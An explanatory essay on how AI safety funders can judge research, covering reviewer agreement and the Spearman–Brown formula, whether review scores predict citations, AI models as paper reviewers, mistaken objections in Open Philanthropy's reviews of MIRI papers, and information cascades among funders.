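Some programmes report far closer agreement between reviewers. Experts assessing proposals for the European Union's Marie Curie research fellowships and training grants agreed closely even before they met, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. But reviewers can agree without helping the funder tell applications apart. Of the four Norwegian funders studied in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers and also the lowest reliability for a single review. Its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, so the scores rarely differed much between reviewers and rarely separated one application from another.

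### How many reviewers are enough

Averaging several reviews removes some of the accidents of who happened to read the work. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the size of the improvement. If one review has reliability r, then

reliability of the average of k reviews = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one review has a reliability of 0.2, two reviews together have a reliability of 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33, and eight have a reliability of 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67. It would take twelve to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

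A funder can use the result to decide how seriously to take a score. Suppose papers usually get 5 out of 10, and two reviewers give a new one an average of 8. If their average has a reliability of 0.33, the funder should move about a third of the way from 5 to 8, so its best guess at the average score from a very large panel is 5 + 0.33 × 3 = 6. If eight reviewers had given the same average, the best guess would be 7.

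Real grant reviews are close to this example. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews and estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. To reach 0.75, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they had about four on average.

The Norwegian data offer little evidence that a funder could reduce disagreement by choosing better reviewers instead of adding more. Reviewers whom funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members. They may have noticed problems on which specialists differ, or they may have received more complicated applications. Correcting for each reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications.

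The formula also assumes that reviewers judge separately. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores reflected opinions peculiar to one reviewer. This would give a single review a reliability of 0.5 and the average of three a reliability of 0.75. But the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, which is what the formula predicts if a single review has a reliability of about 0.3. Reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, so they may have made each other's scores more alike, as the NIH panels did.

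Adding reviewers doesn't correct a mistake that they all share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If every available reviewer lacked the context to see why MIRI had chosen its problems, as MIRI believed, the ratings of twelve reviewers would have been very reliable without measuring what Open Philanthropy needed to know.

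### Whether good reviews predict good results

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than whether they were right, but one test of their judgement is how often the work is later cited. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, so the scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in citations. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

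They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at picking out the best. The difference may be partly because accepted papers had similar scores, which left less variation to predict from. The disappointing result for the 25 NIH applications may have the same cause.

NeurIPS had also asked reviewers whether a paper might have a major impact on part of the field. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, which was better than the quality score but still weak. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clearly written papers are easier to review and to cite. If so, an AI safety group with important ideas and poor writing would do badly on both reviewer confidence and citations.

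Grant reviews have a somewhat better record, at least in medicine. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The relationship remained after they controlled for applicants' earlier publications and grants, institutions and career stages. Reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that a funder could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

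Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data using only the 102,740 grants whose scores were in the best 20%. They chose this group because the NIH was by then often funding only about one application in ten and had to choose among very good ones. Within it, the scores predicted grant productivity poorly. This is compatible with the more favourable earlier finding, because scores can be useful across a wide range of proposals but of very little help in predicting which of two strong ones will do better.

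Both analyses cover only funded research, so neither shows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a recent survey of the evidence, which calls grant review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

Citations are also an imperfect measure of a paper's impact on AI safety. Researchers may cite a safety paper often because it helps them build more capable systems, while a method that one AI company quietly adopts could reduce risk and collect few citations. A funder can therefore learn something from these studies about whether reviewers can predict scientific attention, but hardly anything about whether they can predict impact.

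### The penalty for unusual ideas

Reviewers may also be biased against highly novel proposals, which some funders most want to find. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they knew more about what could go wrong.

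These two tendencies could have opposite effects on the scores of an unusual AI safety agenda. Agent foundations was new to most computer scientists, which would have lowered its scores, but it was also far from most of their specialities, which would have raised them. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger in AI safety, but it suggests that a funder should be careful when comparing a proposal reviewed by a close specialist with one reviewed by a distant outsider. The specialist may give a lower score because they know the field better, not because the proposal is worse.

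Reviewers can be right to give a novel idea a low score, since most unusual ideas fail, but an average score hides the chance of a great success. In *Funding Science in an Uncertain World*, Bjerke, Ottaviani and Oxley (2022) cite evidence that the citations of novel papers vary more, and that other scientists take longer to recognise their value. They describe how Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman struggled for funding during the seven years they spent learning to inject mRNA without provoking a harmful immune response. Other scientists did not see the importance of this work when it succeeded, but it was later used in the COVID-19 vaccines. Like the early grant to Neuronpedia, this example shows that such successes happen, but not how often.

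Suppose a conventional project will certainly produce results worth 1 unit, and an unusual one has a 10% chance of producing 15 units and otherwise produces nothing. The unusual project is worth more on average, at 1.5 units, but a reviewer who predicts that it will fail will be right nine times out of ten. A funder who asks only whether a project is likely to succeed will always choose the conventional one. The funder could instead ask reviewers separately how likely the project is to succeed and how much the work would matter if it did. Reviewers may answer both questions badly, but the funder can at least see how valuable they think success would be, even when they doubt the project will succeed.

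### AI models as reviewers

AI models could make it affordable to review many more papers, including some that no human expert has time for. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, has begun to compare its experts with a model. Its *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* reports early results for 55 papers, mostly in economics and policy, that at least two people had each evaluated. GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion being rated.

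This is better than it sounds, because the human ratings are unreliable too. If one human review has a reliability of 0.3, the average of two has a reliability of 0.46. Even a perfect prediction of what experts in general would think could only reach a correlation of √0.46 = 0.68 with that average. So the model may predict the experts' average about as well as another expert would, though The Unjournal has not yet shown this.

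Its examples also show problems that a correlation can hide. The experts placed a paper on the regrowth of forests at the 50th percentile, and the model placed it at the 87th. One of the experts' main objections, which the model seems to have missed, was that the data used to train the paper's forecasting method included information from the period it was supposed to predict. When The Unjournal asked a model to compare the two sets of criticisms, it still reported a 75% match on this point, because the model's review included some related remarks about whether the results would apply elsewhere. In another case it reported a 90% match between two different errors. A funder who uses one model to check another could easily overestimate both.

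The Unjournal calls these results preliminary and published them in an application to Coefficient Giving for money to continue the work. Newer models may do better. Human evaluation costs The Unjournal about $1,700 per paper, including two experts and administration, and it thinks relying more on models might cut this to about $400.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, gave a model an easier job at ICLR, another machine learning conference. The model commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, for example by pointing out vague criticism. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. This is good evidence that a model can help a human reviewer write a clearer report, but much weaker evidence that a model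 can judge a paper alone.

Running the same model ten times is also quite different from asking ten experts. Averaging the reviews reduces random variation, but all ten will tend to miss the same problems. Applicants can use the same model to revise a proposal until it gets a high score. A funder would probably learn more by asking the model for specific possible flaws, which an expert can then check, than by asking for a mark out of ten.

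### A small field without settled standards

Most of these measurements come from large fields, and they probably apply best to AI safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning, such as an experiment testing whether a detector finds hidden goals in a model. NeurIPS reviewers assess this kind of work every year, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to agree more when they review it for a foundation.

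Reviewers could easily agree less about theoretical or strategic work. Cortes and Lawrence suggested that some of the disagreement at NeurIPS came from reviewers giving different weights to rigour, originality and importance when combining them into one score. AI safety researchers also disagree about whether some kinds of work are useful at all. One reviewer may think a theorem about ideal agents is the foundation of the subject, while another may think no such theorem could ever help. They may well agree about whether the theorem is correct, but the average of their scores would hide that and reflect neither opinion.

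It is also hard in a small field to find the eight or more separate opinions that the Spearman–Brown formula requires, as Open Philanthropy found with MIRI's theorem-prover paper. The few qualified people may have already discussed the work, so a fifth review could add much less than the formula predicts.

Reviewers do best when applications vary widely in quality, as they do for many AI safety funders. Even two short reviews may be enough to identify a proposal with a basic mistake, but they are much less likely to show which of the three best proposals deserves the money.

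A funder can estimate how far its own reviewers agree by sending the same applications to a separate panel. Hesselberg and colleagues call this the most direct test of a panel, but say it is usually too expensive and difficult. A large AI safety funder may be able to afford it. At The Unjournal's price, a second pair of reviews for 20 applications would cost about $34,000, though experts in AI safety might charge more. Twenty applications would give only a rough estimate, but it would apply to the funder's own field and reviewers.

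## What if the error a funder finds is not an error?

Readers, including reviewers, sometimes wrongly believe that a piece of work contains an error, often because they lack context. This *mistaken error detection* can mislead a funder more than an honest "I don't know", because a funder who believes it has found an error has a reason to refuse the grant.

An objection can turn out to be any of four things:

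- *A real error that matters* changes the conclusion. Gelman (2025), in *Who cares when a research claim is found to be in error?*, discusses an economics paper which reported that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on warmer days. Another researcher corrected several errors, such as the use of Greenwich time instead of local time to average daytime temperatures, and added many more years of data. The effect disappeared.
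- *A real error that does not matter* leaves the conclusion standing. Tsitsiklis (2008), in his errata to *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, admitted that one proof in his 1994 paper was "incorrect as written" and supplied a correct proof of the same step.
- *A disagreement about assumptions* can persist when both sides understand the work. An advisor who read MIRI's *Inductive Coherence* for Open Philanthropy in 2016 complained that it described what a reasoner would do eventually, and wanted to know how a system behaves when it has limited time. Soares accepted the description but thought such idealised models could fill basic gaps in people's understanding of reasoning.
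- *A misunderstanding* is the reader's own mistake. Hal Daumé, in *My Giant Reviewing Error*, recalls asking the authors of a journal paper to discuss some earlier work. They couldn't find it and asked for the reference. After five hours of searching, he realised that he had been thinking of a paper by someone else, which was also less relevant than he remembered.

People who recheck published studies make a similar distinction. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) call a claim *computationally reproducible* if the original data and methods give the same result, and *robust* if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. Somebody has probably made a mistake if a claim is not reproducible, but a claim may fail to be robust because two competent analysts made different choices. A result that depends on one particular choice still deserves less trust.

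### Why half-informed readers are at risk

A reader who knows something about a subject, but is not a specialist, can see that a paper departs from the usual method but may not know why. If they object, they can easily be confident, because the objection fits everything they know. A specialist will often know the reason for the departure, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject will rarely object to a proof in it.

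Open Philanthropy published notes that one of its advisors made while reading *Asymptotic Convergence*, MIRI's paper about making predictions when the answers may arrive very late. After reading the abstract, the advisor assumed that the outcomes were independent of one another, as they usually are in such problems. The trivial method of waiting for each answer and learning from it before going on then seemed to work. The advisor wrote that it would be "pretty lame" if this was the paper's algorithm. Further on, the advisor learned that the outcomes were not independent and that some answers might never arrive, so the wait might never end. A less patient reader could have stopped at the abstract and told the funder that the result was trivial.

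Daumé, who studies how computers process language, gives an example from one of his papers. A reviewer claimed, without citing a source, that everyone knew another technique worked better, and the paper was rejected. Daumé's team then tried the other technique and found that it did worse. They later found a paper in which it had done better, but on a quite different task. The reviewer may have remembered a true result and applied it where it did not hold.

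Several reviewers can share such a belief. Four of the seven reviewers of one of Daumé's grant proposals said that other people had already presented the idea several times at a particular conference. His team had looked through eight years of the conference's papers and found nothing like it, though he acknowledges they may have looked in the wrong place.

### How many objections are right

Even a fairly careful reader will make many wrong objections if most papers are sound. Suppose a funder reads 1,000 papers, 10% of which have a serious error. A non-expert would notice half of those errors but wrongly object to 20% of the sound papers. An expert would notice 70% of the errors and wrongly object to 5% of the sound papers.

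| Reader | Correct objections (100 flawed papers) | Wrong objections (900 sound papers) | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| Expert | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| Non-expert who notices as many errors as the expert | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Non-expert who makes as few wrong objections as the expert | 50 | 45 | 53% |

In general, if b is the proportion of papers with a serious error, d is the proportion of those errors that the reader notices, and f is the proportion of sound papers to which the reader objects, then

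share of objections that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI safety research. The calculation also assumes that an objection to a flawed paper identifies the actual flaw, which may overstate the reader's accuracy. But the calculation suggests that a non-expert funder would gain more from checking its objections than from searching harder for errors.

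The non-expert's objection is still useful because it raises the chance of a serious error from 10% to 22%. That is a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to reject the grant. The 22% figure depends heavily on how common errors are. If half of the papers had serious errors, 71% of the same non-expert's objections would be right.

### The objections to one MIRI paper

Before the 2016 reviews, Soares predicted people would accuse *Asymptotic Convergence* of ignoring obvious simplifications from *online learning*, the study of programs that make a series of predictions and learn from the results. He agreed that the paper did not use them, but said most would have changed the problem MIRI wanted to solve. An advisor then found the proof complicated compared with the standard approach, and could not tell whether MIRI needed the complications or did not know the field well enough. An external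 reviewer asked why MIRI had not simply used the *exponentially weighted average*, a standard method of combining forecasters that gives more weight to those with smaller past errors.

Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016). In the example, a program predicts tosses of fair coins. It makes one prediction about the first coin, ten about the second, a hundred about the third and so on, and learns how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. The best prediction is always a 50% chance of heads.

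The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error, so a forecaster who always says 50% loses 0.25 each time. That adds up to 27.75 after three coins and 111 predictions. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. If the third coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 11. The standard method will therefore come to rely on the gambler and predict heads for a later coin that nobody knows anything about. If the third coin lands tails, the method will rely on a gambler who always predicts tails.

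This is a good answer because anyone can check the arithmetic. The reviewer's question was still reasonable. The paper warns that methods that weight forecasters by past performance will have trouble here, but a reader could easily miss that this includes the exponentially weighted average. A funder can also disagree about assumptions, accepting that the standard method fails on MIRI's problem but doubting that the problem matters for AI safety.

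The other external reviewer doubted the example itself, and the dispute is unsettled. It concerns *regret*, which measures how much worse a forecaster has done than the best alternative. If the funder picks the best alternative in hindsight, one of the two gamblers will always have beaten the 50% forecaster after the third coin, by at least 16.75. If the funder must pick before the coins land, each gambler can expect to lose 55.5, and the 50% forecaster is the best choice. The reviewer believed that the standard definition averages over the coin tosses in a way that makes the regret vanish, so MIRI had no reason to abandon it. The definition in the current version of the paper compares forecasters in hindsight before averaging, which supports MIRI's claim. Each side may be right about its own definition. Soares wrote that he agreed with pretty much all of this review, but he did not discuss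 this point. The standard method would follow the gamblers under either definition.

The same reviewer seems to have made a clear mistake that Soares did not point out. The review described the main result as a proof that the algorithm finishes in finite time, and gave this as a reason why a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. But the main theorem shows that the algorithm's predictions approach the best possible ones, as the reviewer had explained earlier in the review. Soares also thought the algorithm was easy to come up with, so he may have seen little to gain by arguing. A funder cannot assume that a grantee will challenge every mistaken criticism.

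### What MIRI corrected and conceded

The first external reviewer also found real gaps in a proof that the main theorem depended on. One came from treating a number that depends on chance as if it were fixed in advance. A die has a 1 in 3 chance of showing at least 5, but it always shows at least the number it lands on, so a limit on the probability that holds for a fixed number can fail for one that depends on the roll. The reviewer suggested how to close this gap. They could not confirm the theorem, but thought MIRI could probably repair the proof with considerable effort.

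Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of his co-authors, published errata and clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper. The current version considers each possible value of the number separately, as the reviewer had suggested, and a footnote makes more precise another definition that it calls "somewhat ill-defined". The problem, which came to light through Open Philanthropy's review, appears to have been a real error that did not invalidate the theorem.

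Soares also conceded a point about a blog post, in which he had written that probability theory forces people to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement they could in principle prove or disprove. An advisor noted that this applies only to probabilities that respect all the logical connections between statements, and that MIRI's own paper seemed to cite work without this requirement. Soares explained that he had meant probabilities useful for reasoning about logic. The correction did not change the paper's results.

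He does not seem to have answered another correction. MIRI had said that Joulani and colleagues, in earlier work on delayed answers, assumed a limit on the delays. The first external reviewer wrote that this was wrong and named the theorem that needs no such limit. The current version still makes the claim. Correcting it would probably not affect MIRI's result, because by the reviewer's account the theorem requires delays to grow more slowly than the number of predictions, and in the coin example they do not. The other external reviewer knew of no earlier paper that considered unlimited delays. A funder could have settled this disagreement between two specialists by asking someone to look up the theorem.

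Soares had also forecast that some external reviewers would wrongly suspect flaws, especially in the theorem-prover paper. He thought a few might say that Gödel's theorem made the paper's results impossible. But the paper's only external reviewer explained why Gödel's theorem did not rule them out. The serious technical objections were to *Asymptotic Convergence*, and those about its proof were justified. Open Philanthropy would have wrongly rejected those objections if it had used his forecast to dismiss such criticism in advance.

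### Missed errors and false alarms

Experiments with planted errors show how much qualified reviewers miss. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who responded found about two on average, and 16% found none.

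In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect.

These figures are less discouraging for a funder who only wants to know whether a paper has a serious problem. In the first experiment, 84% of reviewers noticed at least one of the eight weaknesses. But when a paper has a single fatal error, reviewers have only one chance to notice a problem. Both experiments focused on errors reviewers missed, so they provide little evidence of how often reviewers object to sound work.

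Tests of AI models have begun to measure both missed errors and false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched one of them. Some of the other 94% may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, so the rate of false alarms could be lower than 94%. The models also rarely found the same errors again when the researchers repeated the test.

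In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on a later model, GPT-5, and used it on published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker looked for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas and calculations, and did not judge whether assumptions were reasonable. This probably helped it avoid many false alarms. The 83% is not directly comparable with the earlier test's result, because the experts could confirm any real mistake, however minor, while the earlier test counted only serious errors that people already knew about.

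Stronger models have appeared since both tests. A funder who wants to rely on a newer model could plant errors in some papers that specialists have already checked, leave others unchanged, and count the errors the model misses and the ones it wrongly reports. The hardest cases would be papers like *Asymptotic Convergence*, which people criticised for not using the standard methods. A model that is very good at applying those methods might produce the same criticism.

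### The danger of accepting every explanation

A funder who always accepts the grantee's explanation will rarely catch a bad grantee, because weak researchers can usually produce an explanation too. Real problems are common in the studies David Roodman checks for Open Philanthropy. In about half of those he reanalyses, he has found important bugs, a result that disappears with more data, or a convincing alternative explanation for the result. He sometimes spends months on a single study, rerunning the analysis and looking for faults in the code.

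Roodman's work can change what a funder believes about a whole subject. Marginal Revolution's *The Roodman replication* (2017) quotes his conclusion from many studies of prison and crime that, at typical margins in the United States, imprisoning fewer people has no net effect on crime, though he called the estimate uncertain. Few funders have anyone who can do this kind of work. *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Karnofsky described Roodman as "the gold standard for in-depth quantitative research".

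He chooses studies that matter to a decision, and most of those he has examined were social science or medical studies without a randomised experiment, so his figure of one half does not mean that half of AI safety papers are wrong. The figure is also based on faults he found, and he could be mistaken about some of them. Brodeur and colleagues had six teams examine what predicts whether published results hold up, and most of the teams found that more experienced checkers reported lower reproducibility. Experienced checkers may notice real problems that others miss, or they may know more ways to make a result look fragile.

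The dispute about asylum and temperature shows how researchers can use a plausible explanation to defend a bad result. The original authors admitted that correcting their errors mostly removed the effect, but said it came back when they left out Chinese applicants, who made up a quarter of the cases. They argued that a special law had left judges little discretion over these applicants, so the weather could not have affected those decisions much.

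*Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025) tested this explanation against a study that Heyes and Saberian themselves had cited. In that study, one judge had granted asylum to fewer than 5% of Chinese applicants and another to more than 90%, with the other judges spread between them, so judges seemed to have a lot of discretion. Roodman concluded that the best explanation for the effect in the remaining cases was that researchers or journals had selected striking results, whether or not they meant to.

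### How to check an objection

The easiest remedy is to ask the authors first, in writing and with a precise question. This worked for Daumé because journal authors could ask him for the reference, and he then had to look for it. He thinks at least two rounds are necessary, since a critic who never has to reply can claim anything. Asking helps only if authors find it harder to answer correct objections convincingly than wrong ones. In the earlier example, the non-expert made 50 correct and 180 wrong objections. Suppose authors can convincingly answer 90% of the wrong objections and 40% of the correct ones. The funder is left with 30 correct objections and 18 wrong ones, so 63% are right instead of 22%, but it has dropped 20 real errors. If authors can also explain away 90% of the correct objections, the share stays at 22% and the funder drops 45 of the 50 real errors.

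A third reader can test explanations that the funder cannot. If the expert from the earlier example independently examines the non-expert's 230 objections, the expert might confirm 70% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. That would leave 44 objections, of which 35, or 80%, are right. But if the expert repeats half of the non-expert's mistakes, only 28% of the confirmed objections are right. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, Open Philanthropy would have needed someone who knew online learning and was willing to learn why MIRI had changed the problem.

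The funder should ask what the third reader checked. Gelman thought Roodman's reasoning about asylum made sense, but said he had not read all the papers or vetted the argument himself. His agreement therefore adds little to Roodman's verdict. Roodman also saw a danger in his own role, because a judge who runs new analyses may start to look like one of the parties.

Open Philanthropy has paid for this kind of checking before making grants. In 2022 it hired the Institute for Replication to examine studies behind possible grants on subjects such as immigration and public health (Klemin 2025, *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust*). At first the institute paid researchers $5,000 per study to look for coding errors and test the results under other assumptions. Disputes between authors and checkers can last for months, and somebody has to mediate. Roodman thought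 the journal's rule requiring authors to publish their data and code had done more for quality in the asylum case than peer review had. A funder can set the same condition for experiments on AI models, though this is little help in checking a theory whose assumptions are in doubt.

A funder can also record in advance what would count as a failure. Open Philanthropy asked Soares for forecasts partly for this reason. He said he would be very surprised if an advisor understood precisely why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the result in *Inductive Coherence*, and still thought it had no bearing on the problem. This forecast was hard to prove wrong, because a sceptical advisor would first have to claim to understand MIRI's reasons precisely. The advisor who reviewed that paper thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result. For a disputed proof, the funder and grantee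 could instead agree that the result fails if the authors cannot satisfy a named specialist within three months. This test would be more useful because it would not depend on anyone's claim to understand.

The way a grantee responds is weaker evidence. On the last three steps of Gelman's seven-step ladder of responses to criticism, researchers play down an error they have been forced to acknowledge, try to patch it by misrepresenting what they wrote, and finally attack the critics. Soares conceded several points, praised a harsh review and published corrections, which is much better than any of these. But calling a proof that a reviewer could not confirm "a bit lax" might also look like playing down an error. Researchers with a minor error have good reason to call it minor, and those with a serious one can learn to concede small points gracefully. The funder will usually learn more by asking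 the person who made the objection whether the reply resolves it. Open Philanthropy's published record does not show whether the reviewer who found the gaps ever saw MIRI's clarifications.

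## What goes wrong when funders rely on one another's judgement?

Most donors never commission a review or investigate an objection. They look at who else has given, and this is often sensible. A donor with $5,000 to give would spend a third of it to have one paper reviewed at The Unjournal's price of about $1,700. The 100 hours that Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda would cost the full $5,000 at $50 an hour.

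A specialist funder has also seen far more work than other funders. Coefficient Giving's two main funds for AI safety list 232 grants for 2025 alone, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A large funder may see work that others cannot. For example, MIRI presented its result on logical induction to Open Philanthropy in confidence.

Suppose a specialist funder is right about 80% of research groups and a small donor is right about 60%. If half of all groups are good, a grant from the specialist raises the odds that a group is good to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 1. If the donor has a bad impression of the group, that divides the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, leaving 2.67 to 1, so the donor does best by following the specialist every time. But other people then learn nothing from the donor's decision, which can do a lot of harm when many funders follow one another.

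### How two grants can settle the matter

Two 1992 papers showed that an information cascade can start even when everybody reasons correctly. One of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B.

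The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person works out what that tip must have been and sees that it cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have done so whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and makes the same one. All 100 people end up in A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have learned what it was and chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

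*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies people who either adopt something or reject it, which is closer to a funder's decision. Suppose half of all research groups are good, and each funder's private impression of a group is right 70% of the time. A good impression multiplies the odds that the group is good by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and a bad one divides them by 2.33. Funders decide one after another and give whenever the odds are better than even. The first two funders have good impressions and the next three have bad ones.

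| Funder | Own impression | Odds from earlier decisions | Odds after adding own impression | Decision | Odds if everyone could see all the impressions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | 1 | 2.33 | Gives | 2.33 |
| Second | Good | 2.33 | 5.44 | Gives | 5.44 |
| Third | Bad | 5.44 | 2.33 | Gives | 2.33 |
| Fourth | Bad | 5.44 | 2.33 | Gives | 1 |
| Fifth | Bad | 5.44 | 2.33 | Gives | 0.43 |

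The third funder gives despite its bad impression, because the odds are still 2.33 to 1 in the group's favour. It would also have given with a good impression, so the fourth funder learns nothing from the third grant. If the third through tenth funders all have bad impressions, all ten funders will still give, even though their combined impressions put the odds at 161 to 1 against the group being good.

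Funders who behave like this all end up making the wrong choice about 16% of the time. If eleven funders judged separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only 8% of the time.

### What the example assumes

These figures assume that funders act on their own impressions when their evidence is evenly balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that people in this position toss a coin, which makes the second grant weaker evidence. The third funder's odds that the organisation is good are then only about 1.3 to 1. It still gives, and the sequence ends in the wrong choice about 25% of the time.

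The example also assumes that funders decide in a known order, have equally accurate and independent impressions, and can only say yes or no. Real funders also choose an amount. When people can choose from a continuous range, they generally converge on the right answer, according to work by Lee that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $3 million, which revealed its doubts only to people who knew about the larger sum.

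The example is also too optimistic because it assumes that funders see every refusal. Real funders usually publish the grants they made but not the applications they turned down. Suppose five funders judge a group separately, and two give and three refuse. A donor who sees only the two grants will think the odds are 5.44 to 1 in the group's favour, when they are really 0.43 to 1.

There is evidence that people follow one another in this way. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. It also cites experiments in which employers seemed to treat unemployment as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant. A researcher who has gone a year without a grant might face the same suspicion. But none of these studies is about funders,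 who can often find out more before they decide.

Funders can also have a selfish reason to follow one another. Banerjee mentions a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which people copy one another partly because they are rewarded for convincing an employer that they are right. If a program officer backs a group that every other funder backs and it fails, the other funders will have made the same choice.

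### What happens when funders publish their reasons

If funders publish their impressions as well as their decisions, the fourth funder learns of the third's doubts. The fifth funder then declines, as the last column of the table shows. As more funders look at the group, evidence accumulates and they eventually settle on the right answer.

A little information can also end a cascade. If one funder in the example publishes a bad impression, the odds from earlier decisions fall from 5.44 to 2.33. The next funder with a bad impression is then at even odds and acts on that impression. This works even if a hundred funders have already given, because only the first two grants contained any evidence.

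The order in which funders decide affects how often they are right. Suppose the first funder is right 72% of the time and all the others 70%. The second will follow the first even against its own impression, as will every later funder, so all of them will be right 72% of the time. If the first funder were right only 69% of the time, the second would use its own judgement, and later funders would end up right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the best-informed people to decide last, although they could not easily see how this would happen. They also show that publishing weak evidence before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off.

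A large funder that announces a tentative verdict on a new group could do more harm than one that waits. Banerjee found that people might agree in advance to stop the first few people to decide from seeing one another's choices. Funders could do this by writing down their verdicts before they discuss the group.

### How concentrated the money is

The *AI safety funder bulletin* of 1 November 2026 lists about $566 million in AI safety grants for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. Economists often measure concentration as the sum of the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, here about 1.8.

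The foundation's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, which would make its share 69%. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and it leaves out undisclosed grants.

Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 54% in 2026 if the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s forecasts are right, but they are rough. An earlier edition forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $20 million from Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators advise several donors at once. The November edition forecasts $200 million from Longview and $45 million from Lightcone Commons.

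Some of the other funders also depend on the same donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round of 2026. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this, and Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, is paying $29.03 million. Both have also put money into Lightcone Commons. Sharing donors doesn't necessarily make judgement more uniform, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its own evaluators. Moskovitz may be getting opinions that Coefficient Giving's staff would not have given him.

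Separate funders can also share judges. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, are two of the 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the board that advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. If two of these funders have supported the same group, a donor cannot assume that two people judged it separately.

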